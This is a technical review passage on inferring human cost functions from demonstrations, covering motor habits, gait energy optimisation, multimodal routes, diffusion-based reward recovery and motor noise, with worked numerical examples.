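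The old pattern may be the best one available if people can't control each muscle separately and can only scale a few fixed combinations, known as synergies. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013) gives this some support, since minimising the effort of synergies predicted muscle activity better than minimising the effort of individual muscles. De Rugy and colleagues tested the idea on five people by simulating the wrist mechanics of a different forearm posture. The participants could produce suitable muscle patterns when their arm was really in that posture, but in the simulation they stayed closer to the pattern for their actual posture than to the one that suited the simulated posture. This weakens the synergy explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because feedback from the arm's real position may limit which patterns a person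 can produce.

Learning may also stop once the cursor reaches the target, because no error remains to learn from. In *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems* (2012), a simulated network of 1,000 neurons learned from its errors trial by trial. It stayed suboptimal unless its connections also decayed slightly over time. If people learn this way, they may keep a wasteful pattern because it reaches the target.

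### Walkers who don't move downhill

Walking is a useful test because researchers can measure its energy use from a person's breath, and because people normally prefer the step frequency that uses the least energy. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) changed which step frequency used the least energy. Nine people walked on a treadmill in motorised knee braces that added more resistance at high step frequencies on one day and at low ones on another.

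For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, the walkers kept their old frequency. They then spent 15 minutes trying other frequencies, sometimes freely and sometimes in time with a metronome. Afterwards, when the braces penalised high frequencies, they settled 5.7 percent below their old frequency and saved 8.1 percent of their energy. When the braces penalised low frequencies, they settled 6.9 percent above it and saved 4.0 percent. Frequencies further from their old one would have reduced the resistance more, so they were not just avoiding it.

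Selinger, Wong and colleagues tested 36 people in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits* (2019) to find out which part of the exploration mattered. They always penalized high step frequencies. The table shows how far the walkers ended up from their old step frequency when they could choose freely.

| Experience with the resistance | People | Change in frequency |
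|---|---|---|
| First 12 minutes, those who adapted unprompted | 6 | −8.0% |
| First 12 minutes, everyone else | 30 | +0.8% |
| Just after first being held 10% above the old frequency | 5 | +1.7% |
| Just after first being held 15% below it | 4 | −6.6% |
| End of the session, after trying several frequencies | 9 | −4.8% |

The six people who adapted without prompting had varied their step frequency more beforehand, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent compared with 1.1 percent for the rest. But across all 36 people, this variability accounted for only 22 percent of the differences in adaptation.

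The gait the others settled on depended heavily on the one they had just been using. Those the metronome had held at the high frequency went back to their old frequency within about four steps. Those it had held at the low frequency moved up gradually, over about 20 steps, and stopped near the new optimum, which no one had shown them. That looks like a local search. Eight other people followed a metronome through the whole range of frequencies, finished at their old one, and stayed there when they could first choose, so passing through the better gait was evidently not enough to make them adopt it. The groups of four and five are small, although the difference between them is large.

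Outside the laboratory, people vary their gait much more, which ought to help them find one that uses less energy. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, had ten people walk two kilometres outdoors in the braces, mostly on paths with slopes and bends. On these paths, step frequency varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill. The lowest-energy gait would have saved the walkers 8 percent of their energy, and they took an average of 451 steps within 2 percent of it. After 20 minutes, they showed no consistent change.

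Wong and colleagues suspect that the walkers couldn't work out what to change. A step that takes less energy may also be slower, wider or further downhill than the previous one, and it takes many steps to separate these effects. On a level treadmill with a metronome, only step frequency changes. They also acknowledge that walkers outdoors may have put stability or something else ahead of saving energy.

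These studies are easy to misread as evidence about local optima. Selinger and colleagues approximate the cost of walking in the braces with a formula that has only one basin. If $q$ is the percentage change from the old step frequency, then

$$C(q) = 1 + 10\left(\frac{q}{100}\right)^2 + \frac{q}{60} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The last two terms come from the braces. The cost falls steadily from $q = 0$ to its minimum at $q = -8.3$, so a walker who stays at the old frequency is not at a local minimum.

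Local and global methods therefore lead to the same mistake here. Suppose we know everything except the weight $w$ that a walker puts on the braces' terms. The minimum is then at $-8.3w$. A walker who stays at zero appears to have a weight of 0, and one who ends the session at $-4.8$ appears to have a weight of 0.58. With either method, we would conclude that the second walker came to care about the extra effort during the session, when they had probably just discovered how to reduce it.

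### Whether habits are optimal after all

A habit may still be the best choice once we count the effort of planning or of processing information. The clearest version of this argument concerns use-dependent bias, the tendency of movements to drift towards ones a person has recently repeated. For instance, after many reaches straight ahead, a reach to a target on the right lands slightly too far to the left.

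Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, explain this as the result of limited information processing. A person who makes the same movement whatever the target needs no information about the target, while a person who tailors each movement precisely needs a lot. Mutual information measures this tailoring. If $x$ is the direction of the target and $u$ is the direction of the reach, minimising the average cost under a limit on mutual information gives

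$$P(u \mid x) \propto h(u)\, e^{-\beta C(x, u)}$$

Here $h(u)$ is the overall distribution of reaches, regardless of the target. The formula is the maximum entropy model with an extra factor for habit. Suppose the cost is half the squared error, and $h$ is a bell curve centred on the repeated direction $x_0$ with variance $1/\epsilon$. The average reach is then

$$\frac{\beta x + \epsilon x_0}{\beta + \epsilon}$$

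If $\beta$ is nine times $\epsilon$, a reach to a target 30 degrees from the repeated direction lands 3 degrees short.

This account predicts a larger bias in the non-dominant hand, because that hand is more variable, which Deng and Haith interpret as a lower $\beta$. They had 28 people reach to seven targets, with the middle one appearing far more often than the others. Without any bias, the reach direction would change by one degree for every degree the target moves, a slope of 1. Repetition reduced the slope by 0.072 in the non-dominant hand and 0.039 in the dominant hand.

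Deng and Haith also predicted that faster reaches would show less bias, because there is less time to correct a bad start. They estimated that halving the duration multiplies the cost of an initial error by 6.73. With $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ unchanged, a bias of 3 degrees would shrink to about 0.5 degrees. In earlier data from 16 people, the bias appeared in slow reaches but not in fast ones. They argue that simpler Bayesian accounts, in which people combine what they see with an expectation about where the target will be, can't explain this.

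The speed result supports a narrower claim than the theory's name suggests, namely that each bit of information adds a fixed amount to the total cost, so people use more information when errors cost more. A fixed limit on information would not predict the result, because the same policy still has the lowest average cost when every cost is multiplied by 6.73. When the targets are normally distributed, a limit of $I$ bits produces a bias equal to $2^{-2I}$ of the distance, whatever the size of the costs. A bias of 3 degrees in 30 corresponds to 1.7 bits, and one of 0.5 degrees to 3.0 bits, so the limit would have to nearly double when the movement takes half as long.

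Neither version makes the tense wrist optimal, because always relaxing takes less effort than always tensing and no more information. If $h$ were optimized, it would favour relaxing.

The formula can reproduce the tense wrist only if $h$ reflects what the person happens to have done before. Even then, someone who has done three relaxed trials followed by three tense ones has used both equally often, so the formula should favour relaxing, which takes less effort. If we give recent trials more weight, so that each counts half as much as the one after it, the habit factor favours tensing by 8 to 1. This outweighs the extra effort as long as $\beta$ times the cost difference is below $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. That may describe the habit accurately, but it doesn't show that the habit is worth having.

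The cost of searching more plausibly justifies the walkers' behavior. Under the walking formula, trying frequencies up to 15 percent either side of the old one raises the average cost by 0.11, while walking at the optimum lowers it by 0.07. Five minutes or so at the new frequency would therefore make up for three minutes of searching. But the walkers didn't know that a better gait existed. If only one in ten changes in conditions offered an improvement, making up for the search would take about 49 minutes on average, and keeping the old frequency would be sensible for a short walk. Selinger and colleagues similarly suggest that constant exploration would be a poor general strategy, because many changes in conditions don't call for a new gait.

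Search costs might explain why walkers explore little, and an experimenter could test this by controlling what walkers expect. One group would experience many changes that reward a new gait, and another group many that don't. If both groups then explored equally little, search costs would be a poor explanation. But the general claim that people are optimal under some cost can't be refuted, because one can always add a term that makes the observed movement optimal. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, note that treating a fitted cost as the cause of a movement assumes that it will also predict new movements.

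### Implications for the choice between basins

Three separate questions bear on different parts of the likelihood: whether people improve a movement locally, whether they leave a poor basin, and what makes them leave.

People often improve locally. *Neuromuscular control*, a 2023 review, cites experiments in which muscle activity and energy use fell as people learned new tasks. Ganesh's participants relaxed as far as their chosen solution allowed. The useless muscle and the first 12 minutes in the knee braces are exceptions, and they are evidence against the likelihood within the basin. Local and global methods share that likelihood, so the exceptions give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

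The basin-probability term depends on whether people leave a poor basin for a better one, and only the wrist experiment tests this directly. Its participants didn't switch reliably, even after practising the better solution. When they did switch, they returned to a solution they had used recently, whether or not it was the easier one. For people who behave this way, a basin probability calculated from the cost alone will be wrong, and leaving the term out is safer.

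Direct instruction was the most dependable way to get people to switch solutions. In the wrist task, five seconds of guidance was usually enough. Most treadmill walkers adapted after trying a lower-cost gait, while natural variability was enough for only six of 36 on the treadmill and had no consistent effect outdoors. Another person's example may also help. Ganesh and colleagues mention high jumpers, who refined the straddle technique for years before Dick Fosbury introduced the flop. So a demonstrator's having come across the alternatives isn't enough to justify keeping the basin-probability term. The case is stronger if the person has practised several routes and keeps returning to the same one from different starting habits.

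Deng and Haith's formula suggests a compromise. We can multiply each basin's share of the partition function by a factor $h_k$ that grows with how often the person has recently used that basin:

$$p_k = \frac{h_k Z_k}{\sum_m h_m Z_m}$$

If all the factors are equal, this is the ordinary global model. If the factor for the demonstrated basin is far larger than the others, its probability is close to 1 and the term disappears, as in Levine and Koltun's method. In the cup example, passing on the left has a cost of 2, passing on the right has a cost of 3, and the basins are equally wide. If practice has made the factor for the right 19 times as large as the factor for the left, the right-hand route is seven times as likely, and the model can fit a preference for it without changing the weights. The factors have to come from a record of what the person did before the experiment, because a large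 factor can't be distinguished from a low cost using the demonstrations alone.

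## Demonstrations that solve the task in several different ways

A set of demonstrations often contains more than one route. Some people walk past a pillar on the left and others on the right, or one person does both on different days. Statisticians call such data multimodal. Many inverse methods fit a single bell curve to the data, and when there are two routes, this can produce a cost function that doesn't describe any of the demonstrators.

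### What averaging does to the weights

Suppose a pillar stands in a corridor, and $a$ is a walker's sideways distance from its centre in metres. Half of the walkers' positions are centred on $a = +1$ and half on $a = -1$, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has the mean and variance of the pooled data, which are 0 and $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. The most likely path under this Gaussian runs through the pillar, where nobody walked. The Gaussian's precision, which is one over its variance, is 0.99, while the precision within each group is 100.

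To see what happens to the weights, let the cost be

$$C(a) = \frac{w_L}{2}a^2 + w_O\, e^{-a^2/2}$$

The first term is the extra path length and the second is a penalty for being close to the pillar. The cost has minima where $e^{-a^2/2} = w_L/w_O$, and its curvature there is $w_L a^2$. Minima at $\pm 1$ with a curvature of 100 therefore require $w_L = 100$ and $w_O \approx 165$.

In the middle of the pillar, the slope is zero for any weights and the curvature is $w_L - w_O$. A Gaussian centred there with a variance of 1.01 requires only that $w_L - w_O = 0.99$. Any penalty on large weights then pushes $w_O$ to zero and $w_L$ to 0.99. The fit therefore implies that the walkers don't mind hitting the pillar, even though every one of them kept about a metre away from it.

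The error is harder to spot when most people choose the same side. If 90 percent pass on the right, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.37. A path at 0.8 looks reasonable, but the matching weights are 4.2 on length and 5.8 on the pillar, both more than 20 times too small. The pillar's weight is also 1.38 times the length weight instead of 1.65.

A bilevel method can average too if it compares one predicted path with all the recordings. With an even split, predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1.01, while predicting $+1$ gives 2.01. The outer loss is therefore lower for weights that send the walker through the pillar. This doesn't happen if the inner solver starts separately at each recording.

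Levine and Koltun's local likelihood also avoids averaging, because it expands the cost around each demonstration separately. For two walkers at 0.9 and 1.1, the likelihood is highest at weights of about 100 and 163, close to the true values. Because the cost is symmetric, moving either walker to its mirror-image position on the left does not change the result.

### When the choice of side is informative

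The local likelihood is also the same whether 50 or 90 percent of the walkers pass on the right. Suppose there is a draught on the left, and we add a feature for it. Under the full maximum entropy model, a 90 percent share on the right means the right-hand route's cost is about 2.2 lower, as in the commuter example. This difference is evidence about the draught only if walkers compare the two sides each time, rather than keeping right by convention or following the person in front.

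Moving the starting point can help distinguish these cases. If everyone starts $s$ metres further to the left, the cost of the left-hand route falls by about $100s$ and that of the right-hand route rises by about $100s$. A shift of 1.1 centimetres should therefore produce an even split, and a shift of 2.2 centimetres should send 90 percent to the left.

Real walkers are unlikely to be that sensitive. If they respond gradually over a larger range of shifts, cost probably influences the choice, but more weakly than it influences their steering. Sun and colleagues allow for this by modelling the choice between options separately. If nearly everyone still passes on the right after a shift of 20 centimetres, a convention is more likely.

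### One cost with several optima, or several costs

An even split between left and right has at least two explanations. The walkers may all share one cost with two equally good minima, or half may prefer the left and half the right, perhaps because some like to walk by the windows and others avoid the glare.

Suppose each walker's preferred side costs 10 less than the other, and this difference is constant within each side. A walker then picks the preferred side more than 99.99 percent of the time, and the slope and curvature within each side are the same as under the shared cost. If we record each person only once, both explanations predict the same two clusters with the same spread, so we can't tell the two explanations apart however many people we record.

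Recording each person repeatedly helps a little in distinguishing a shared cost from individual preferences. If people share a cost and choose independently each time, the chance that someone takes the same side ten times in a row is about 0.2 percent. If they have individual preferences, it is close to 100 percent. But habit would also keep people with a shared cost to one side.

Changing the context provides better evidence. If everyone starts 2 centimetres further to the right, the right-hand route gains an advantage of 4. Under the shared cost, about 98 percent of people should then pass on the right. Under individual preferences, the share should stay at about 50 percent, because an advantage of 4 doesn't outweigh a preference of 10. A habit could also keep the share at 50 percent. Moving the windows to the other side would distinguish habit from preference, since people who like windows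 should switch sides too.

A single person can also appear to switch cost functions during one trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* gives the example of a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but chooses another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Its method assigns each intention its own reward function and infers when the driver switches between them. However, a single cost function with a weight on tolls would explain both routes without any change in what the driver wants. A recording may therefore seem to involve several cost functions partly because of which features the researcher included.

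### Mixtures and clusters

The simplest fix keeps one cost but replaces the basin probability with a free parameter for each route, the share of people who take it. The shares and the cost weights then appear in separate terms of the log-likelihood, so we can fit them separately. The best estimate of each share is the observed fraction, and the weights come from the likelihood within the basin. The result is the local method plus a record of how often people took each route. It predicts behaviour well in the same corridor, but it can't predict how the shares will change if someone moves the pillar. A model that keeps the basin probability can predict that change, but only if cost determines which route people choose.

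If people really have different costs, we need a separate set of weights for each group, and usually nobody has labelled the recordings. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, handle this with expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that demonstration $i$ came from group $j$:

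$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j\, P(u_i \mid w_j)}{\sum_m \rho_m\, P(u_i \mid w_m)}$$

Here $w_j$ is the set of weights for group $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the group's share of the demonstrations. The procedure then sets $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ and refits $w_j$ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, counting each demonstration in proportion to $z_{ij}$. It repeats both steps for a fixed number of rounds.

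In one test, two simulated experts crossed a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle, one avoiding the puddles and the other ignoring them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave the method 12 unlabelled paths and allowed five groups. Only two of the five policies it found were distinct, and the other three were copies of them. After the first round, the method assigned one of the second expert's paths to the first expert with probability 0.3, because either expert could have taken it.

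They also had a person imitate four driving styles on a simulated three-lane highway, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit every car. They then used the method to continue a new drive in one of these styles. Clustering worked better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the styles into a single cost function. Pooling averages the preferences of a driver who avoids cars and one who aims at them, just as a single Gaussian averages the two sides of the pillar.

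Clustering has the opposite risk, because expectation-maximization could report two kinds of people when there is only one. In the corridor, two groups with opposite preferences fit the data exactly as well as one cost with two minima. A penalty for extra parameters would favour the single cost for its simplicity, without providing evidence that the walkers share it.

The number of groups is also hard to choose. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, a prior that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start expectation-maximization from a clustering of the demonstrations by their features. This clustering wouldn't separate left from right if the only features were path length and distance from the pillar, because mirror-image paths have the same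 values. That would be appropriate, since no cost built from those features could distinguish the two sides.

### Imitating each route separately

Some methods learn to reproduce several routes without inferring a cost. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other. One controls the simulated driver, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that driver's behaviour from the recordings. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the driving network an extra input, a code that stays fixed throughout a trajectory, and adds a reward when a third network can infer the code from the driving. This encourages the driving network to behave in recognisably different ways for different codes.

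"InfoGAIL: Interpretable Imitation Learning from Visual Demonstrations" trained a model on 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car in a racing simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The model's latent code, learned without labels, matched the side of overtaking for 81.9 percent of the recorded state-action pairs, compared with 55.4 percent for K-means clustering and 90.8 percent for an image classifier trained with labels.

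Plain GAIL, which has no latent code, overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because the discriminator scores each moment separately, so the system never has to match a whole trajectory. Each moment can then resemble some recording even though nobody drove the whole path.

InfoGAIL separates the routes, but it outputs a driving policy rather than a reward function. Li and colleagues also assume that the frequency of each code is known before training and set the two codes to be equally common, so the frequencies give no information about what the driver prefers. *Situated GAIL* (2019) adds that InfoGAIL can't represent several reward functions, because the code is an input to the driving network but not to the discriminator.

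### Covering every route or settling on one

When a model is too simple to represent both routes, the measure of fit determines how it fails. Let $p$ be the distribution of the demonstrations and $q$ the model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch, and it has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]$$

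Maximum likelihood minimises the first divergence, the forward one. This divergence becomes very large if the model assigns almost no probability to something people did, so researchers call it mode-covering. The second divergence, the reverse one, becomes very large if the model assigns high probability to something people never did. It is called mode-seeking because a simple model can keep it small by putting nearly all its probability on one route. The table gives both divergences for the corridor with an even split.

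| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian centred on the pillar, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| One Gaussian on the right, variance 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues for the reverse divergence because learning one good route is often enough to do a task. In its experiments, methods based on the forward divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL uses, interpolated unsafely between routes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also argues for the reverse divergence for safety reasons, but acknowledges that the learned behaviour may be less varied than the expert's.

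This argument is good when a robot only has to get past the pillar. It is weaker when the goal is to infer a cost, because a model that keeps only the right-hand route discards the evidence that people also accept the left. The model may also keep the less popular route. If 90 percent of people pass on the right, the reverse divergence is 0.11 for a Gaussian on the right and 2.3 for one on the left, but both are local minima, so a fit that starts on the left can stay there.

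The choice of divergence matters much less if the model can represent both routes. At the true weights, the full maximum entropy model has a peak on each side of the pillar, so maximum likelihood doesn't average the routes. However, the model's partition function is difficult to compute.

### Planning several routes at once

The multi-route planner of So and colleagues could help. It builds a quadratic approximation of the cost around each candidate trajectory. Each gives a Gaussian over actions and a local value, which is the expected cost still to come minus a bonus for randomness. If $V^{(n)}$ is the local value of candidate $n$ and the temperature is $\alpha$, the combined value is

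$$V = -\alpha \log \sum_n e^{-V^{(n)}/\alpha}$$

The resulting policy is a mixture of Gaussians, with each component weighted in proportion to $e^{-V^{(n)}/\alpha}$. The planner keeps the best trajectory found so far and periodically replaces the others with samples from this mixture. In the experiments it did so every eight iterations, which gave higher-cost trajectories time to improve before the next resampling. With eight trajectories, sixteen iterations on a simulated car took 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the standard planner.

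The method of So and colleagues solves the forward problem and does not infer a cost. But the sum in their formula approximates the partition function, so an inverse method could use it to adjust the weights, provided the candidates stay spread out. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024) warns that they may collapse to a few routes during optimisation. If every candidate ends up on the right of the pillar, the sum omits the left-hand route.

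The formula also counts some routes more than once. If three candidates reach the same minimum on the right and one reaches an equally good minimum on the left, the formula gives the right-hand route three quarters of the probability. An inverse method would have to merge the three duplicates before applying the formula.

### Similar options and the duplicates problem

Choice theorists have long known of a similar difficulty, the duplicates problem. The maximum entropy model, which roboticists often call the Boltzmann model, treats every trajectory as a separate option. If there is one route on the left and an equally good one on the right, the model predicts an even split. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the predicted share on the left to 25 percent.

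In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle, two mirror-image routes around it, and a worse route through it that served as the attention check. The other group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

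In the first group, 47.5 percent chose the left. Bobu and colleagues used this figure to account for any general preference for one side. The table compares the second group's choices with the two models.

| | Share choosing the left |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Prediction with similarity correction | 47.5% |
| Observed, 37 people | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. With 37 people, the share's standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the study is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but can't show that the corrected one is exactly right. People also chose between drawings of whole routes, and they may choose differently while moving.

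The correction divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories:

$$P(u) \propto \frac{e^{-C(u)}}{\int s\big(\Phi(u), \Phi(\tilde u)\big)\, d\tilde u}$$

The similarity $s$ is a bell curve that falls as the features of the two trajectories differ more. In the example with four routes, each right-hand route counts for a third, so the prediction returns to an even split. The correction also reduces the advantage that the maximum entropy model gives wide basins if the movements in them have similar features.

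The result depends heavily on which features define similarity. If the only features are path length and obstacle contact, all four routes count as identical, so each has the same number of neighbours and the predicted share on the left is again 25 percent. For the user study, Bobu and colleagues assumed that people see the right-hand routes as a group, which requires a feature such as average position. They suggest comparing the trajectories directly if suitable features are unknown.

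In simulations, each model inferred the cost better when the demonstrator followed that same model. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The researchers estimated the partition function from random sets of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. For the laptop task, the corrected model's inferences from a single demonstration were more consistent across sets of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but not across larger sets. When the data from all 12 people were pooled, the corrected model was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, which couldn't be checked because the participants' true costs are unknown.

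### Costs from diffusion models

Robotics researchers now often use diffusion policies to imitate people who solve a task in different ways. They add random noise to recorded actions and train a network to remove it. To remove the noise, the network has to learn the score, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. A robot then starts from a random action and follows the score towards a likely one. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such policies imitate behaviour without modelling why an action is desirable.

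Under the maximum entropy model, however, the score also contains information about the cost. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ plus the cost of what follows, with the usual allowance for randomness. The probability of the action is $e^{-Q(x,u)}/Z(x)$, and since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the action,

$$\nabla_u \log P(u \mid x) = -\nabla_u Q(x,u)$$

The score does not depend on the partition function. Ji and colleagues train a network to output an energy whose negative gradient with respect to the action is the score. This energy equals $Q$ up to an unknown constant for each state, so it can be used to rank actions within a state but not to compare states. Because $Q$ includes future costs, the energy may not carry over to a robot with different dynamics. Their method succeeded in 93.8 percent of trials on five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2 percent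 for a standard diffusion policy. On two of these tasks, a robot trained on the energy, centred within each state, did nearly as well as one trained on a detailed hand-designed reward.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, go on to recover the cost of each step. They first fit $Q$ to the score, then estimate the missing constant for each state and subtract the discounted future cost from $Q$. The demonstrations alone don't determine these constants, so they prefer values that keep the implied rewards small, and they set future reward to zero once an episode ends. Across six simulated tasks, the average correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the best competing method.

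So both methods recover more than a policy, provided the demonstrators follow the maximum entropy model. But they learn from slopes, which give little information about how routes compare. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that fitting a model to the score of two fully separated clusters leaves their relative sizes undetermined.

In the corridor, the slope of the log-probability (the score) at 0.9 is 10, whether 50 or 90 percent of people pass on the right. The scores in the two cases differ noticeably only within a few centimetres of the pillar's centre, where there are no data. Ji and colleagues prove that if the score is wrong by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the comparison between two actions is wrong by at most $\eta$ times the distance between them. An error of 1.1 across the 2-metre gap between the two sides shifts the log-odds by 2.2, which can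 turn an even preference into odds of 9 to 1. That error is only about 1 percent of the largest slope in the gap, which is almost 100.

Diffusion models are partly protected because they train at many noise levels. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre makes the two clusters overlap. Many noisy samples then fall in the middle, where the slope is 0 for an even split and 0.79 for a 90 percent share on the right.

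Recent papers disagree about how much this helps. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) claims in its title that diffusion models learn the right mixture proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that the proportions can still be wrong at noise levels where the clusters are separate, and that averaging over all noise levels during training may not fix this. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves for a simpler model that, at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the proportions vanishes as the clusters move apart.

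Ji and colleagues use every noise level to generate actions, but they evaluate the energy at a level close to zero, where the comparison between routes is least reliable. Evaluating it at a much higher level made the reward worse, and success on one task fell from 95.3 to 72.6 percent. Chen and colleagues add a requirement that each recorded action have a better $Q$ than slightly altered versions of it. They apply this requirement only to nearby actions because several different actions may be optimal, so the requirement doesn't help compare distant routes.

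*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* suggests finding the clusters first, fitting a model to each, and weighting each model by its number of samples. This gives the clusters the right proportions, but if we then interpret the combined log-probability as a cost, we assume that demonstrators choose between clusters based on cost.

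## Motor noise mistaken for preference

Even people who take the same route don't repeat it exactly, and part of the scatter is unintended motor noise. The maximum entropy model treats all of the scatter as evidence about cost. This distorts the inferred cost weights within a single basin, so it affects both local and global methods.

### How execution noise changes the weights

Suppose a person aims at a point on a table, and missing it by $\delta$ costs $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top W \delta$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weights. Under the maximum entropy model, the points the person means to hit have covariance $W^{-1}$. If the arm then adds an independent error with covariance $S$, the recorded endpoints have covariance $W^{-1} + S$. A method that leaves out execution noise chooses the weights that match this total, so it infers

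$$\hat W = (W^{-1} + S)^{-1}$$

Suppose the true weights are 4 on left-right errors and 1 on near-far errors, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 in each direction.

| | Left-right | Near-far |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of the intended endpoints | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance of the recorded endpoints | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fitted weight | 2 | 0.8 |

Both weights shrink, which on its own would only make the person look less consistent. But their ratio also falls, from 4 to 2.5, because the same amount of noise has a larger effect in the direction where the person is more careful. More data doesn't correct the fitted ratio, which is about 2.5 after both 100 and 10,000 reaches, although its standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

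The wrong ratio can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a robot has to choose between missing by 1 centimetre to the side and missing by 1.8 centimetres in depth. Under the person's own weights, the penalty is 2 for the sideways miss and 1.62 for the miss in depth. Under the fitted weights, the penalties are 1 and 1.30, so the robot would choose the sideways miss, which the person would like less.

Noise also limits how large the fitted weights can be. With a noise variance of 0.25, no fitted weight can exceed 4, however much the person cares. A true weight of 100 on left-right errors would appear as 3.8. As the noise grows, $\hat W$ approaches $S^{-1}$, the inverse of the motor noise covariance, and hardly depends on the person's preferences.

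The ratio is unchanged if the noise is proportional to the intended variation in every direction. Even then, the fit makes the person look less decisive about routes than they are. If execution noise doubles the variance everywhere, a local fit halves every weight. Suppose two basins are equally wide and one has a cost 3 lower under the true weights. The person takes the better route on 95 percent of trips, but the halved weights predict 82 percent.

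Execution noise also leaves the fitted ratio of the weights unchanged if the average movement determines that ratio. In the earlier button example, the average reach of 8 centimetres fixed the ratio at 4. If we add execution noise with a variance of 0.25 to those reaches, both fitted weights halve, but the average stays at 8 and the ratio at 4. In the example with two directions, the average endpoint is the target whatever the weights are, so the ratio has to be estimated from the scatter.

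### Caution about one's own noise

The conclusion drawn from the button example holds only if the noise doesn't change what the person aims for. People have some sense of how accurate they are and may choose their movements accordingly. A slow reach, or one that stays well away from the cup, could then reflect caution about error rather than a dislike of speed or of being near cups.

The best-known version of this idea depends on signal-dependent noise, which grows with the size of the motor command. *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (Harris and Wolpert, 1998) models people as choosing movements that reduce the scatter of their endpoints around the target. Since larger commands are noisier, people who choose this way avoid them even if they don't mind effort. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review, describes models based on this noise as giving one cost function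 for both eye and arm movements. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (Fischer, Fleig and colleagues, 2021) explains the trade-off between speed and accuracy in the same way. A larger command moves the mouse pointer faster but makes it more likely to miss.

To see how caution imitates effort, suppose that a command $u$ moves the hand $u$ centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of $ku$. With a weight of $w_1$ on effort and $w_2$ on missing a button 10 centimetres away, the expected cost is

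$$\frac{w_1}{2}u^2 + \frac{w_2}{2}\left[(u - 10)^2 + k^2 u^2\right]$$

The noise adds a term in $u^2$, just as effort does. A method that ignores the noise and fits the average reach therefore infers an effort weight of $w_1 + k^2 w_2$. For example, someone who doesn't mind effort but has very noisy commands, with $k = 0.5$, should aim at 8 centimetres. We would conclude, as in the original example, that their effort weight is a quarter of their accuracy weight, when it is zero.

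Motor noise can also make a person look averse to speed. Suppose the time a reach takes has a cost proportional to $1/v$, where $v$ is its speed, and the endpoint's standard deviation is $kv$. If missing the target costs $\frac{w}{2}$ times the squared error, the expected cost of missing is $\frac{w}{2}k^2v^2$. Someone with the same preferences but twice the noise should move 37 percent more slowly. If we ignored the noise, we would infer that this person dislikes speed four times as much as the first.

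Suppose a person reaching past a cup incurs a cost of 100 for knocking it over, which happens whenever the hand passes within 4 centimetres of the cup's centre, and a cost of $0.05a^2$ for a detour of $a$ centimetres. If the hand's position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the person should aim to pass 6.9 centimetres from the centre. A person with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres should aim for 9.0 centimetres. If a method attributed the second person's path to a dislike of being near cups, a robot using the inferred cost would make the same wide detour. With the true cost and a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, the robot would pass 4.4 centimetres from the centre.

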